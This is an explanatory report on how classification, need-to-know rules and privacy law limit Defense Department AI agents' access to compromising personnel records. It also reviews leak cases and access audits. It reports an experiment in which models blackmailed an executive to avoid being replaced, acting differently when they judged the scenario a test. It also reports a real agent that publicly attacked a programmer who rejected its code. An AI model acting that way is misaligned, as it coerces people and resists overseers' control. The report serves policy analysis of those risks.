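# Need-to-Know Rules and Privacy Law as Limits on What Defense AI Agents Can Read About Personnel

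## Defense AI agents and the records that could compromise people

The US Department of Defense (which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) has more than three million service members, civilians and contractors. Its networks hold their security-clearance questionnaires, disciplinary files, medical charts and pay records, along with large amounts of email. Some of these are compromising records, meaning that their exposure could embarrass or discredit the person they concern, or help someone coerce that person. Since 2025 the Department has been putting AI agents on the same networks. Security policy, privacy law and access software all restrict who may read personnel records, but these restrictions were designed mostly for human readers, and it is often unclear whether a given one would stop an agent.

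An AI agent is a language model that can search, open files and act through software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) lists typical jobs such as replying to emails, updating software, and gathering material for a report and drafting it. To do a job, the model writes a request to a tool, such as a search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the results as text. The model then uses the results to write its next request, and repeats this until the job is finished. An agent can therefore read only what people give it and what its tools return.

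### How an agent gets information

The simplest way for a record to reach an AI model is for a user to upload it. Software splits the document into passages, finds the ones closest to the user's question and gives them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform, started out this way. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (January 2026) listed PDF, Word and plain-text uploads among the platform's current functions, and links to Marine Corps data sources among the planned ones. When uploads are the only route, a compromising record reaches the model only if a person selects and uploads it.

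When an assistant can search connected stores, that person no longer chooses what it reads. The main example is Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Your AI assistant in the DoD environment* (2025), the version in the Department's cloud answers from the user's own work content and runs inside programs such as Outlook and Teams. Microsoft's *Copilot connectors are available for U.S. Department of Defense environment* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had added connectors that bring in outside data sources. Someone who asks such a tool why a colleague missed three weeks of work doesn't need to know that a relevant message exists or where it is. GenAI.mil also has a searchable store, though of less sensitive material. CDAO (2026), the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, announced in June that it was moving a search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy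 documents onto the platform.

An agent can also query a database directly. One such database is the War Data Platform, formerly Advana, which pools logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data from across the Department. Olness (2026), in *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, a set of official slides from August, explains that users can connect agents they build on GenAI.mil to the platform's live datasets. An agent with that connection can answer questions whose answers aren't in any single document. For example, if the platform held the data and the user had the rights to it, the agent might identify which members of a unit took unplanned leave soon after a court garnished their pay.

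Several of the examples are aspirations, which Olness labels as visionary, and a backup slide shows the prompt used to start an AI tool drafting the briefing. Still, Olness describes the link between GenAI.mil and the War Data Platform as working now on the unclassified network. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* adds that in November 2026 a Pentagon task force was using both platforms to build tools for military units.

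### GenAI.mil and its rule on personal data

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025 with one model family, Google's Gemini. Versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok followed on August 31, 2026. Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to join. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, attributes its absence to the Department's refusal to accept the contract terms Anthropic wanted against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons.

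Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes a senior official as saying that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by September, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. A day later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported another official's weekly count that was higher than that all-time total, so the two officials were presumably counting different things. By either count, more than half the workforce has tried it.

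Agents arrived in March 2026 with Agent Designer, a Google tool that builds an agent from a plain-language description. Users made more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. By mid-April they had run 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is about eleven sessions per agent, which suggests that a few agents were popular and many were little-used experiments. By June the CDAO was citing "hundreds of thousands" of agents. The popular ones draft staff paperwork, such as after-action reports. People can also share the agents they build with their teams, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*.

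All the models on GenAI.mil are approved at Impact Level 5. Impact levels are the Department's grades for cloud services, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest grade for unclassified data and covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which law or policy requires agencies to protect. Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, says GenAI.mil already hosts models at those levels. Military Times (2026) describes it as a Level 5 platform for unclassified work, which fits better with Harper's quote from an official who spoke of the secret and top secret networks as a plan. The grade applies to the security of the cloud as a whole and does not determine which employee, or whose agent, should open a particular file.

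A separate rule covers personal data, and it has not changed in substance since the launch. As of December 2025, the Department had issued little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data, according to people who spoke to DefenseScoop for *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. The Marine Corps order of January 2026 approved the platform for CUI but not for personally identifiable information (PII), protected health information or classified material. Military Times reported in August that Navy guidance sets the same limits, and Olness calls all three kinds of data "strictly prohibited". The Department wrote the rule for a chat window with an upload button, but the rule now has to govern agents that can query live datasets, possibly including personnel data.

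The rule is also awkward to apply, because most PII is itself CUI. The Department of the Navy's *User's Guide to Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (2026) tells staff who mail documents containing PII to put the standard CUI cover sheet inside the wrapping. The cloud may therefore lawfully hold a letter of reprimand, but the user may not put one there, and the user has to notice the difference. Such cases come up quickly in office work. The early uses that troops described to DefenseScoop included awards packages and performance reviews, and it is hard to draft a performance review without identifying anyone.

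### Where the compromising records sit

Compromising records are scattered over systems with different owners, and the owner matters, because each one decides separately what an agent may connect to.

| Record | What could compromise someone | Where it usually sits | Usual status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel vetting file | Debts, drug use, foreign contacts, relationships, some mental health history | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the investigations; security offices | CUI |
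| Disciplinary and inspector-general files | Allegations, witness statements, punishments | Commanders' and legal offices; inspectors general | CUI |
| Medical records | Diagnoses, prescriptions, counseling | MHS GENESIS, the military's electronic health record | CUI, with extra health-privacy rules |
| Pay and leave data | Garnished wages, debts, unexplained absences | Defense Finance and Accounting Service; the services' personnel systems | CUI |
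| Email | Anything people write to each other | Mailboxes in the unclassified cloud; separate mail on classified networks | Mixed, often unmarked |

Very few of the records that could compromise people are classified. Officials classify information when its release would damage national security, and Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, forbids them to classify it to spare a person embarrassment. Records of a counterintelligence inquiry can be classified, as can a vetting file that reveals secret work, but an affair, a bankruptcy or a drinking problem is normally recorded in an unclassified file. The Department's strictest protections, those for classified information, therefore mostly don't apply to these records, which are at the same unclassified level as GenAI.mil and its agents.

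An agent working for an employee does not fill in the request form that outsiders must use to get a service member's record. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Guidance Memorandum (GM) to Air Force Instruction (AFI) 33-332* (2026), a private third party requesting a record must supply the member's signature. Staff compare it with a signature already on file, check every redacted record before release, and pass the request up for a second review.

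A supervisor who forwards a medical note, or keeps a spreadsheet of pending disciplinary cases on a shared site, puts a copy of the record in a place that its official custodian doesn't control. The Air Force memorandum orders new tools for the owners of SharePoint and Teams sites, so that colleagues can find only properly governed content there.

### Why anyone worries about an agent reading them

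An agent that reads a compromising record might repeat it to someone who shouldn't have it. A more unusual worry is that the agent itself might use the record. This worry comes largely from an experiment that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in 2025.

The researchers invented a company, Summit Bridge, and gave a model the role of "Alex", an agent overseeing the company's email. Alex could read every message and send its own without human approval. Among the routine mail, the researchers planted emails revealing that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to shut Alex down and replace it. Without telling the model to threaten anyone, they instructed it in the main version to serve American interests, while the company was turning toward a global outlook.

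The team first ran this with Claude Sonnet 3.6 controlling a real computer, on which it clicked its way through a simulated email system, and the model sent Johnson a veiled threat. A text-only version then allowed 100 runs for each of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80. Others did so far less: GPT-4o in 15 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick not at all until the researchers adjusted the prompt. (Google, OpenAI and the makers of Grok also supply GenAI.mil, with newer models.)

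The blackmail rates measure how these models behaved in a deliberately contrived scenario, and are little guide to how often an agent in an office would face a similar situation. The researchers closed off the decent alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable, and refined the prompts until their own models misbehaved. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, although the emails about the affair were still in the inbox. With the threat alone, GPT-4.1's rate dropped from 80 percent to zero, while Claude Opus 4's stayed at 86 percent.

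In one follow-up, however, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first judge whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was a test.

The developer of the Claude models reports that later versions, from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onward, have not blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. That is a real improvement, but the scenario is famous and developers can train against it, and GenAI.mil doesn't offer Claude models. In at least one unstaged case, an agent in ordinary use has put pressure on a real person, though this was much milder than blackmail. Breaking Defense recounts that after a programmer who maintained a public Python resource rejected an agent's proposed code change, the agent published essays accusing the programmer of prejudice against AIs, apparently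 with no human telling it to.

For the question of access, the most important detail of the experiment is that the agent broke no access rule. Its job was to read Johnson's mail, so a system that checked its identity and permissions at every step would have approved every message it opened. Its only wrongdoing was what it did next. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* bases its policy argument on this point. Security officials define an insider threat by authorized access and harm, and an agent can meet both conditions, but most of the government's insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". Apollo, which tests models for this kind of conduct, concedes that behavior in a laboratory doesn't necessarily carry over to deployment, but the gap in the rules exists either way.

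If an agent can do harm with mail it was entitled to read, protecting people requires keeping compromising records out of its reach. The limit can be the lack of a connection to the records, software that blocks access, or a rule that forbids it.

An agent with no connection to a record has no tool for reaching it, whatever its prompt or motive. That protection lasts until someone builds a connection or copies the record. Where a connection exists, software can check each request against a list of permissions and refuse those that aren't allowed. Olness says an agent on the War Data Platform inherits the user's own permissions, so it cannot query a dataset closed to that user. This protection works only if the list is correct. A rule such as the ban on PII in GenAI.mil depends on people obeying it, and the Marine Corps order that states the ban names no mechanism for catching a breach. Giving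 the rule to the model as well provides only partial protection. When Anthropic explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 percent to 37 percent.

How well a medical report is protected from an AI agent depends on where it is stored. If it is in the health record system, an agent with no link to that system can't read it. On a shared site, its protection depends on the site's permissions. Once it is an attachment in a supervisor's own mailbox, the software has no basis for blocking the supervisor's agent, so the only protection left is the rule on who may read the report.

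## Need-to-know and compartments: how access is decided

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a person may read classified information only with a security clearance (a favorable decision on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information. For the most sensitive programs, an official must also approve each reader by name.

### How a person gets access

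An agency has to establish that an employee's job will require classified information before it opens a clearance case. Investigators then check the employee's questionnaire, and adjudicators decide the highest level of information the employee may see. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, correspond to how much damage a leak could do to national security.

Need-to-know comes later and is much less formal. The order defines it as a determination within the executive branch that someone "requires access to specific classified information" to carry out or help with an authorized government function, but it doesn't name who makes that determination. *Access to Classified Information*, the 1995 executive order on clearances, gives the decision to "an authorized holder" of the information, meaning someone who already has lawful access. So an engineer with a secret test report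 decides whether a colleague who asks for it needs to see it, usually on the spot and without a form. On a shared network, whoever sets a folder's permissions makes the same decision in advance, for many people and documents at once.

Compartments have stricter access rules. Sensitive compartmented information covers intelligence sources and methods, while special access programs mostly protect weapons, technologies and military operations. Only a few senior officials can create a special access program. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules won't protect it. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), each candidate goes through a separate nomination process, with a written package and a review, and can be refused. Successful candidates get an "indoctrination"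 briefing and sign a debriefing acknowledgment when they leave.

| Step | Who decides | What goes on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Adjudicators, after an investigation | Questionnaire, investigation report, decision |
| Nondisclosure agreement | The person who signs it | The signed form |
| Need-to-know | Whoever holds the information or sets the folder's permissions | Usually nothing beyond the permission list |
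| Compartment or special access program | An official with authority over that compartment or program | Request, justification, approval, signed agreement, access list |

A person's duties sometimes establish need-to-know. An archived Department of Defense instruction on special access programs deems eligible employees to have a need-to-know if they have assigned legal, audit, investigative or oversight duties for those programs. An eligible auditor therefore doesn't have to convince the program's staff that the audit justifies access.

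### An agent in the same seat

The order sets conditions under which a "person may have access", and an agent can't meet them. It has no finances or foreign contacts to investigate, and it can't sign a nondisclosure agreement that a court would enforce against it. An agent fits much better under the order's definition of an automated information system, which is hardware or software that processes information. Agencies must ensure that these systems "prevent access by unauthorized persons". On this reading, the agent is equipment, and need-to-know applies only to the people who receive its output.

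Applying need-to-know only to the person who receives the output works for a printer, but less well for software that chooses which documents to open and can then send email. Under that reading, an agent could read everything on a classified network without breaking the rule, as long as each answer went to someone entitled to it. Executive Order 13526 defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, and its drafters had no reason in 2009 to settle whether software can gain knowledge.

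Apollo Research proposes vetting models more like staff, through adversarial tests in the setting where they will work, followed by continuous monitoring and a procedure for withdrawing access. These measures would help the Department judge whether an agent is trustworthy, but not whether it needs to open a given file.

The definition of need-to-know calls for a decision about specific information and a particular recipient. Three people could plausibly make that decision for an agent, but none of them does. The authorizing official, who accepts the security risk of running a system and signs its approval to operate, decides what grade of data the platform may hold and never looks at individual files. The system owner decides by category, choosing which datasets to connect and which roles may query them. The user knows the task but often doesn't know which documents exist or what they contain.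 In practice, the agent's software combines the decisions of all three.

Access also depends on whether the need attaches to the agent, the user or the task. If it attaches to the agent, the agent gets a service account with fixed rights, and everyone who uses the agent can benefit from all of those rights unless something filters its answers. If it attaches to the user, the agent inherits the user's permissions, as Olness says agents on the War Data Platform do. However, people accumulate permissions from every job they have done, and most of those permissions have nothing to do with the task at hand. Attaching the need to the task fits the order's wording best, because the definition ties need to a function. But someone then has to say in advance which records the task requires, and much of an agent's appeal is that no one has to do that.

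The Department requires an aide who reads a general's classified mail to have their own clearance and need-to-know, because the aide also learns what is in it. Whether an AI agent should need the same when it fetches documents for a user who already has the need depends on what the agent can do with them. The user's need seems sufficient for a search tool that displays a document without retaining it, but it is a much weaker justification for an agent that keeps notes and writes to other people.

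Some systems for classified work already come close to limiting an agent by task. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes an analyst on Iraq whose assistant searches a private library of documents related only to that work. The assistant can't answer a question about spies in China because the library has no reports on them. It runs a commercial model on secure servers, and many such systems delete the exchange when the session ends. Restricting the library this way works well when subjects are easy to separate. Personnel records are harder to separate because a person's awards and reprimands both concern that person and are often kept in the same office's folders.

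### An agent recommends officers for a post

Suppose a colonel is choosing a deputy and asks an agent to recommend officers. The agent reads the candidates' performance reports, which the colonel's duties plainly require. One major's reports have a four-month gap, so the agent searches for the major's name and finds a disciplinary file on the legal office's shared site. The colonel handled an early stage of the case and can still open the file. The file contains an allegation that the major had an affair with a subordinate. Investigators never substantiated it, but the agent ranks the major last.

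Every software check passed because the platform was approved for this grade of data, the site's permissions included the colonel, and the colonel had asked for a recommendation for a deputy. But the colonel got access to the file to deal with the case, and nobody has decided that choosing a deputy is also a reason to read it.

The colonel might well have decided that it was, since misconduct bears on whether someone should command others. Federal law requires the services to give many officer promotion boards credible adverse information, but it also gives the officer a chance to see that information and comment on it. The agent's search reaches similar material with no notice to the major. The Army's electronic personnel record, iPERMS, also has a restricted folder for documents that selection boards and career managers shouldn't normally see, but the folder doesn't protect a copy on the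 legal office's site.

If need-to-know were tied to the task, the software could let the agent open performance reports and require the colonel's approval before it opened anything else. The colonel would then make a real need-to-know decision, and there would be a record of it. Even this would leak some information, because a request to open a disciplinary file on the major reveals that the file exists.

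Many staff don't yet have an agent this capable. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official with access to GenAI.mil who complained of having no programming interface to it and no way to build agents or put it inside an inbox. Agent Designer had been available for months by then, so the official may have meant agents that connect to other systems. The live link to the War Data Platform suggests that such connections are coming, though unevenly.

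### Why compartments seldom cover a personnel file

Neither document in the example was classified, so the executive order's need-to-know rule did not apply. Federal rules for CUI are looser and generally let a holder share CUI for any "lawful government purpose", which includes filling a post, unless a law or a marking restricts it further. The main additional restriction on personnel records comes from the Privacy Act, which has its own need-to-know test.

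Compartments protect classified information, so they rarely cover an ordinary personnel file. The White House's 2009 order allows officials to classify information only if it concerns one of eight subjects, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction. Staff discipline, debt and health are not among them. A reprimand can end up in a compartment if it would reveal something secret, for instance that the person worked on a secret aircraft, but otherwise a file stays outside however humiliating its contents are.

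Compartments remain important for agents on the classified networks, where commercial models are already in use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) traces the tools there to prototype contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. A compartment can keep such a tool from reading the name of a foreign informant, but it would rarely protect an officer's divorce papers, because they are seldom kept in one.

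The most damaging personnel files may not need a compartment, though, because they sit in separate systems with their own access lists. The main system for clearances is the Defense Information System for Security (DISS), which records eligibility decisions and reported security incidents. National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) handles the questionnaires and investigations, and the intelligence agencies keep clearance records in a classified database called Scattered Castles. Medical records are in MHS GENESIS. A DISS account requires a formal request and a role in personnel security. The colonel in the example wouldn't normally have an account, so an agent with the colonel's permissions couldn't search DISS either.

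Keeping personnel vetting files in a separate system protects them better than need-to-know does, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at the time of the search. But the separation is less permanent than it looks, since an official can connect two systems, or copy an extract from one into the other, without changing the rules on classified information. The Department's leaders have been pressing for more connections.

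### Orders that widen access

In a January 9 AI strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) treats closed databases as an obstacle. The memo authorizes the chief digital and AI officer, who heads the CDAO, to direct the release of any Department data to "cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines". An office that refuses a CDAO data request must justify the refusal within seven days to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who can resolve the dispute or take it to the Deputy Secretary. The memo also gives all components 30 days to deliver catalogs of their data and requires parallel treatment for intelligence data. Two of its seven priority projects build AI agents, one for battle management and one for office work.

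A valid purpose is easier to show than a need, because under need-to-know the work has to require the information, whereas a purpose can be valid even if the information would merely be useful. A holder who doubts a requester's need can ordinarily refuse, but under the memo an office that refuses the CDAO must now justify the refusal to a senior official within a week. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's warning from the same month: "Data hoarding is now a national security risk". A records manager who has heard that warning may not want to refuse a request for a personnel database.

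The condition about security guidelines limits the power because those guidelines include need-to-know for classified information. On a careful reading, the CDAO therefore can't order a secret document released to someone whose work doesn't require it. But the memo doesn't define the guidelines. It also doesn't mention privacy, so the only privacy limits on these releases come from privacy law itself. The phrase "cleared users" helps little with agents or unclassified files, because agents have no clearances and unclassified files don't require them.

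The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (March 2025) bears more directly on compromising records because it covers *unclassified* ones. It requires agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records, data and software systems so they can look for waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that hindered this access. They also had to review their system of records notices, the public descriptions that the Privacy Act requires for files on individuals. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues that the order goes against good data-security practice and sacrifices privacy.

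The order gives access only to designated officials, for a stated purpose and "to the maximum extent consistent with law", so an ordinary supervisor's agent gains nothing from it. The risk comes from the few officials who are designated, because an agent that inherits their permissions could search across systems that used to have entirely separate readers.

The Department is also reconsidering how it decides what is classified. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports on an October memo in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blames current procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Feinberg orders a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help with classification. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the Department's authoritative reference for original classification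 decisions. The 2009 order reserves those decisions for authorized individuals, so an official would still have to make each one unless the order changed. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce human marking errors but could also misclassify information faster. A file marked too low would be open to more people and to their agents.

### What a board could waive and what only Congress can change

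The January memo creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". The board can't waive executive orders, although the phrase read literally would cover them, because the Secretary can't set aside a President's order or give a board the power to do so. The board can waive the Department's own rules where no order or statute requires them. These appear to include a data owner's local approval procedures, any steps in the special access manual that go beyond what the President and Congress require, and at least part of the ban on personal data in GenAI.mil.

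The board cannot change the need-to-know rule for classified information, but the President could do so alone. Presidents have replaced the classification order several times, and the 2009 version revoked one from 1995. Congress has mainly required that rules exist. The U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), the section on access to classified information, requires the President to establish access procedures that bind every department, but leaves much of their content to the President.

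Only Congress can remove that requirement, the reports it demands on special access programs, the Atomic Energy Act's controls on nuclear weapons data, or the Privacy Act. Of these, only the Privacy Act protects an ordinary disciplinary file. Executive Order 14243 has to give way wherever it conflicts with the Privacy Act, but a bill introduced in December 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), would write the order into statute. If Congress enacted the order's access rights, courts might have to work out how the two statutes fit together, depending on the wording.

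### Training a model on classified data

All of these rules control who can open a record. Training a model on the record creates a different problem, because the model can then output the information without anyone opening the record again.

According to *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, The Decoder's March 2026 account of MIT Technology Review's reporting, the Department was discussing secure data centers where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified material. The Department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. It planned to test this first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. At the time, models on classified networks could read secret documents to answer a question but did not learn from them.

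When a model retrieves a document, software can first check whether the user has permission to see it. Training works differently, because each passage slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model then contains no separate documents that an access list could protect. If the training data came from several compartments, anyone who can use the model might be able to extract material from all of them. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told German that in such a case "Compartmentalization goes out the window". His company sells part of the retrieval alternative, but the technical point doesn't depend on that.

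myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek account of the same plans, relays a concrete version of the worry from Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center. A model might reveal an operative's name to military users who lack the right clearance. How likely this is depends on the data and the training. Models memorize only part of what they train on, and passages that appear many times are the most likely to come back word for word. But that makes the leak hard to rule out by testing, since a secret that a hundred prompts fail to extract may appear on the next one.

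The Department could train a separate model for each compartment and admit only that compartment's members. This would preserve the access list, but it would be expensive and would give up the connections across compartments that make a jointly trained model attractive. Information would also be harder to withdraw from a model than from a document library, because reliably removing what the model learned from a document may require retraining it without that document.

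The reported plans concern material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, not personnel files. Apollo Research notes that developers have reportedly already fine-tuned models on some Department data, which means training existing models further on a narrower set of material. If that set included disciplinary files or office email, the access lists on the originals would no longer determine who could learn their contents.

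## How often cleared people have gone beyond their need-to-know

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all had valid clearances when they leaked US secrets, and they took most of the material using access they already had. The investigations that followed show how need-to-know fails, but not how often, because each began after a leak had become public. Audits of who opened medical and personnel records give some idea of how often it happens.

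### Manning and the diplomatic cables

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who needed intelligence on the war there for her job. Her account on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's secret-level network, also gave her access to State Department cables about countries that had no part in the war. According to Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*, the Defense Department had asked several years earlier for State's documents to be put on SIPRNet as a resource for the military. In effect, a single need-to-know decision covered everyone on the network.

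The Washington Free Beacon's *Compromise of Classified Docs Reveals Army's Generation Gap* recounts how Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents on Iraq and Afghanistan as well as the cables. The Department had begun in 2008 to install stronger security tools on its computers in the United States, but an official told senators that doing the same in Iraq was not easy because the systems there were too "cobbled together."

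The warnings about Manning concerned her behavior more than what she read. She overturned a table of computers in December 2009, according to testimony reported by The Washington Times (2013). A superior described her "bizarre behavior" in a memo for the record but didn't send it up the chain of command. CBS News quotes an official as saying that her immediate supervisors also neglected the procedures for overseeing the secure area. The Army later took action against 15 people.

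### Snowden and his colleagues' files

Snowden was a contract systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, and some of his work involved moving large numbers of files between servers. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) describes how, starting in the summer of 2012, he used two download tools that were already on the network for administrators. He gave them lists of page addresses, sometimes generated by a short script, and they copied everything at those addresses.

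Snowden used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, and persuaded several co-workers to give him their credentials so he could reach files closed to him. Some of the drives belonged to people involved in filling a job he had applied for, and he searched those for human resources files and material on the hiring decision. This part of the case is the most relevant to compromising records. Snowden also took personal data on thousands of intelligence employees and contractors.

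The committee puts the total at about 1.5 million documents. In its review, it is openly hostile to Snowden, who said he acted to inform the public, and its staff did not interview him or his co-workers directly. But the account of his methods is based largely on the NSA's reconstruction. The copying set off no alert for abnormal traffic because moving data in bulk was his job. When a fellow administrator asked about how full his drive was, Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

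### Teixeira and the night shift

Teixeira maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts. He needed access to JWICS, the top-secret intelligence network, to keep it running. He did not need to read the intelligence on it, but his account let him. The FBI believes he began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022. He first posted rewritten text, then around January 2023 began posting photographs of Top Secret documents, some of which gave troop locations. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

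The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that colleagues had noticed his reading on four occasions:

- In July or August 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence content. His supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down.
- On September 15 a colleague saw him copying from intelligence products onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred it and to stop research he had no need for, but nobody checked what the note said or whether he destroyed it.
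- On October 25 he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with what appeared to be top-secret material. His superiors again ordered him to stop.
- On January 30, 2023 a colleague caught him viewing intelligence once more.

Security officials eventually received what the inspector general calls a "substantially minimized version" of all this, without the memos that supervisors had written. Three people who understood their duty to report had intentionally withheld details. Some in the unit feared that security officials would "overreact". The inspector general says full disclosure could have ended the leak several months earlier.

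Supervision was weakest at night, when a crew of three might be alone in the facility, mainly to watch the air conditioning and answer the phones. Nothing monitored what they printed, and Teixeira took printouts home. After Manning's leaks, the Department had disabled writing to removable media on most terminals on SIPRNet, a different network from the one Teixeira used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) relays officials' assurance that the remaining terminals would report any writing to removable media as it happened.

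The unit had also confused him and his colleagues about the rule. It encouraged computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work was important, and the inspector general judged these briefings improper. Some staff thought a clearance and a JWICS account entitled them to read anything they could find there. The inspector general partly blames the usual definition of need-to-know, which lets whoever holds the information decide who needs it. On a network where readers fetch documents themselves, no holder is present to refuse. A few standards for top-secret compartmented information therefore also require readers to acquire only what they need for their work.

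The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023).

### What the counts show

None of these cases shows how often cleared people go beyond their need-to-know. The inspector general says that "many personnel" disregarded the requirement but doesn't say how many. Known leaks give only a minimum, because a person who reads a file out of curiosity and tells nobody will seldom be caught. Figures from insider-threat programs would also be too low where they depend on colleagues' reports. For example, the Air Force has a hub that collects signs of insider threats from its bases, but Teixeira's unit never sent it a proper report.

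Medical records allow a better estimate, because the software logs who opens them. For its *Audit of the Department of Defense's Controls on Health Information*, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2021) obtained the logs for 38 people who had become well known through news coverage. In all, 1,410 users had opened their records. The auditors picked 44 users whose access looked suspicious, for example because they worked far from the patient or opened the record just after a news story, and asked the services to explain each user's access. The services confirmed that 7 users were authorized and 15 were not. They couldn't determine whether the other 22 were authorized, but the auditors considered it unlikely.

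The audit found that at least 15 of the 1,410 users, or about 1 percent, had no authority to look. The auditors asked only 44 users for explanations, and they picked the cases that looked worst. The share of that group without authority, a third or more than four-fifths if the unsettled cases count, therefore can't be applied to all users. Well-known patients also attract more curiosity than most. After a gunman killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, the Air Force noticed a spike in staff opening the killer's medical file, according to *Your medical files may be at risk* (Dissent, 2014), a summary of a Military Times report. The summary gives no count.

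The most complete figures come from outside the Department of Defense. On March 24, 2015, the House committee chairman Jason Chaffetz was questioning the head of the Secret Service at a hearing. Eighteen minutes after it began, a Secret Service agent looked Chaffetz up in the agency's database and found an unsuccessful job application from 2003. By April 2, when the story reached the press, 45 employees had opened the record about 60 times. Only four had even an arguable need, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation into the Improper Access and Distribution of Information* (2015). (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent.)

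A follow-up audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, *USSS Faces Challenges Protecting Sensitive Case Management Systems and Data* (2016), reports that 5,414 employees had access to the database and that each could see everything in it, whatever their role. Over nine days, 41 of them, or about 0.8 percent, read Chaffetz's record without needing to. They made up 91 percent of the employees who read it. The inspector general thinks that hundreds of people heard what they found.

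### Too much access, or the right access misused

An excess grant is access that the system allows but the person's duties don't require. Narrower permissions can remove it. A misused grant is access that the person's duties do require, but that the person uses for something else. Narrower permissions can't prevent that misuse, so the remaining controls are supervision, logging and punishment.

| Case | What the duties required | What the system also allowed | Failure |
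|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Intelligence on the war in Iraq | Cables about unrelated countries | Excess for the cables; misuse for the Iraq reports |
| Snowden | Moving files and running servers | Reading colleagues' drives | Misuse for the bulk copying; excess for the drives |
| Teixeira | Maintaining a top-secret network | Reading the intelligence on it | Excess |
| Military health records | Treating or supporting particular patients | Opening many other patients' records | Excess, partly by design |
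| Secret Service database | Records relevant to each role | Every record | Excess |

Some of the excess access is deliberate. The Department of Defense (2023), in a report to Congress on access to health information, explains that one patient's care may involve a physician, a laboratory, a pharmacy and several hospital departments. Restricting each record to a named doctor would make that care slower and sometimes dangerous. The department therefore leaves records fairly open but requires some users to justify their access. If a patient has no current admission, no appointment in the next seven days and no active order linked to the user, the older record systems require a reason and then unlock the record for 24 hours. MHS GENESIS, their replacement, requires a first-time user to state a relationship to the patient. Senior officials can opt for tighter limits on their own files.

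### What carries over to an agent

Excess grants carry over to agents almost entirely. An agent that inherits Teixeira's permissions can read what Teixeira could read, and it needs no motive to do so. (Wrongly set file permissions add to the excess.)

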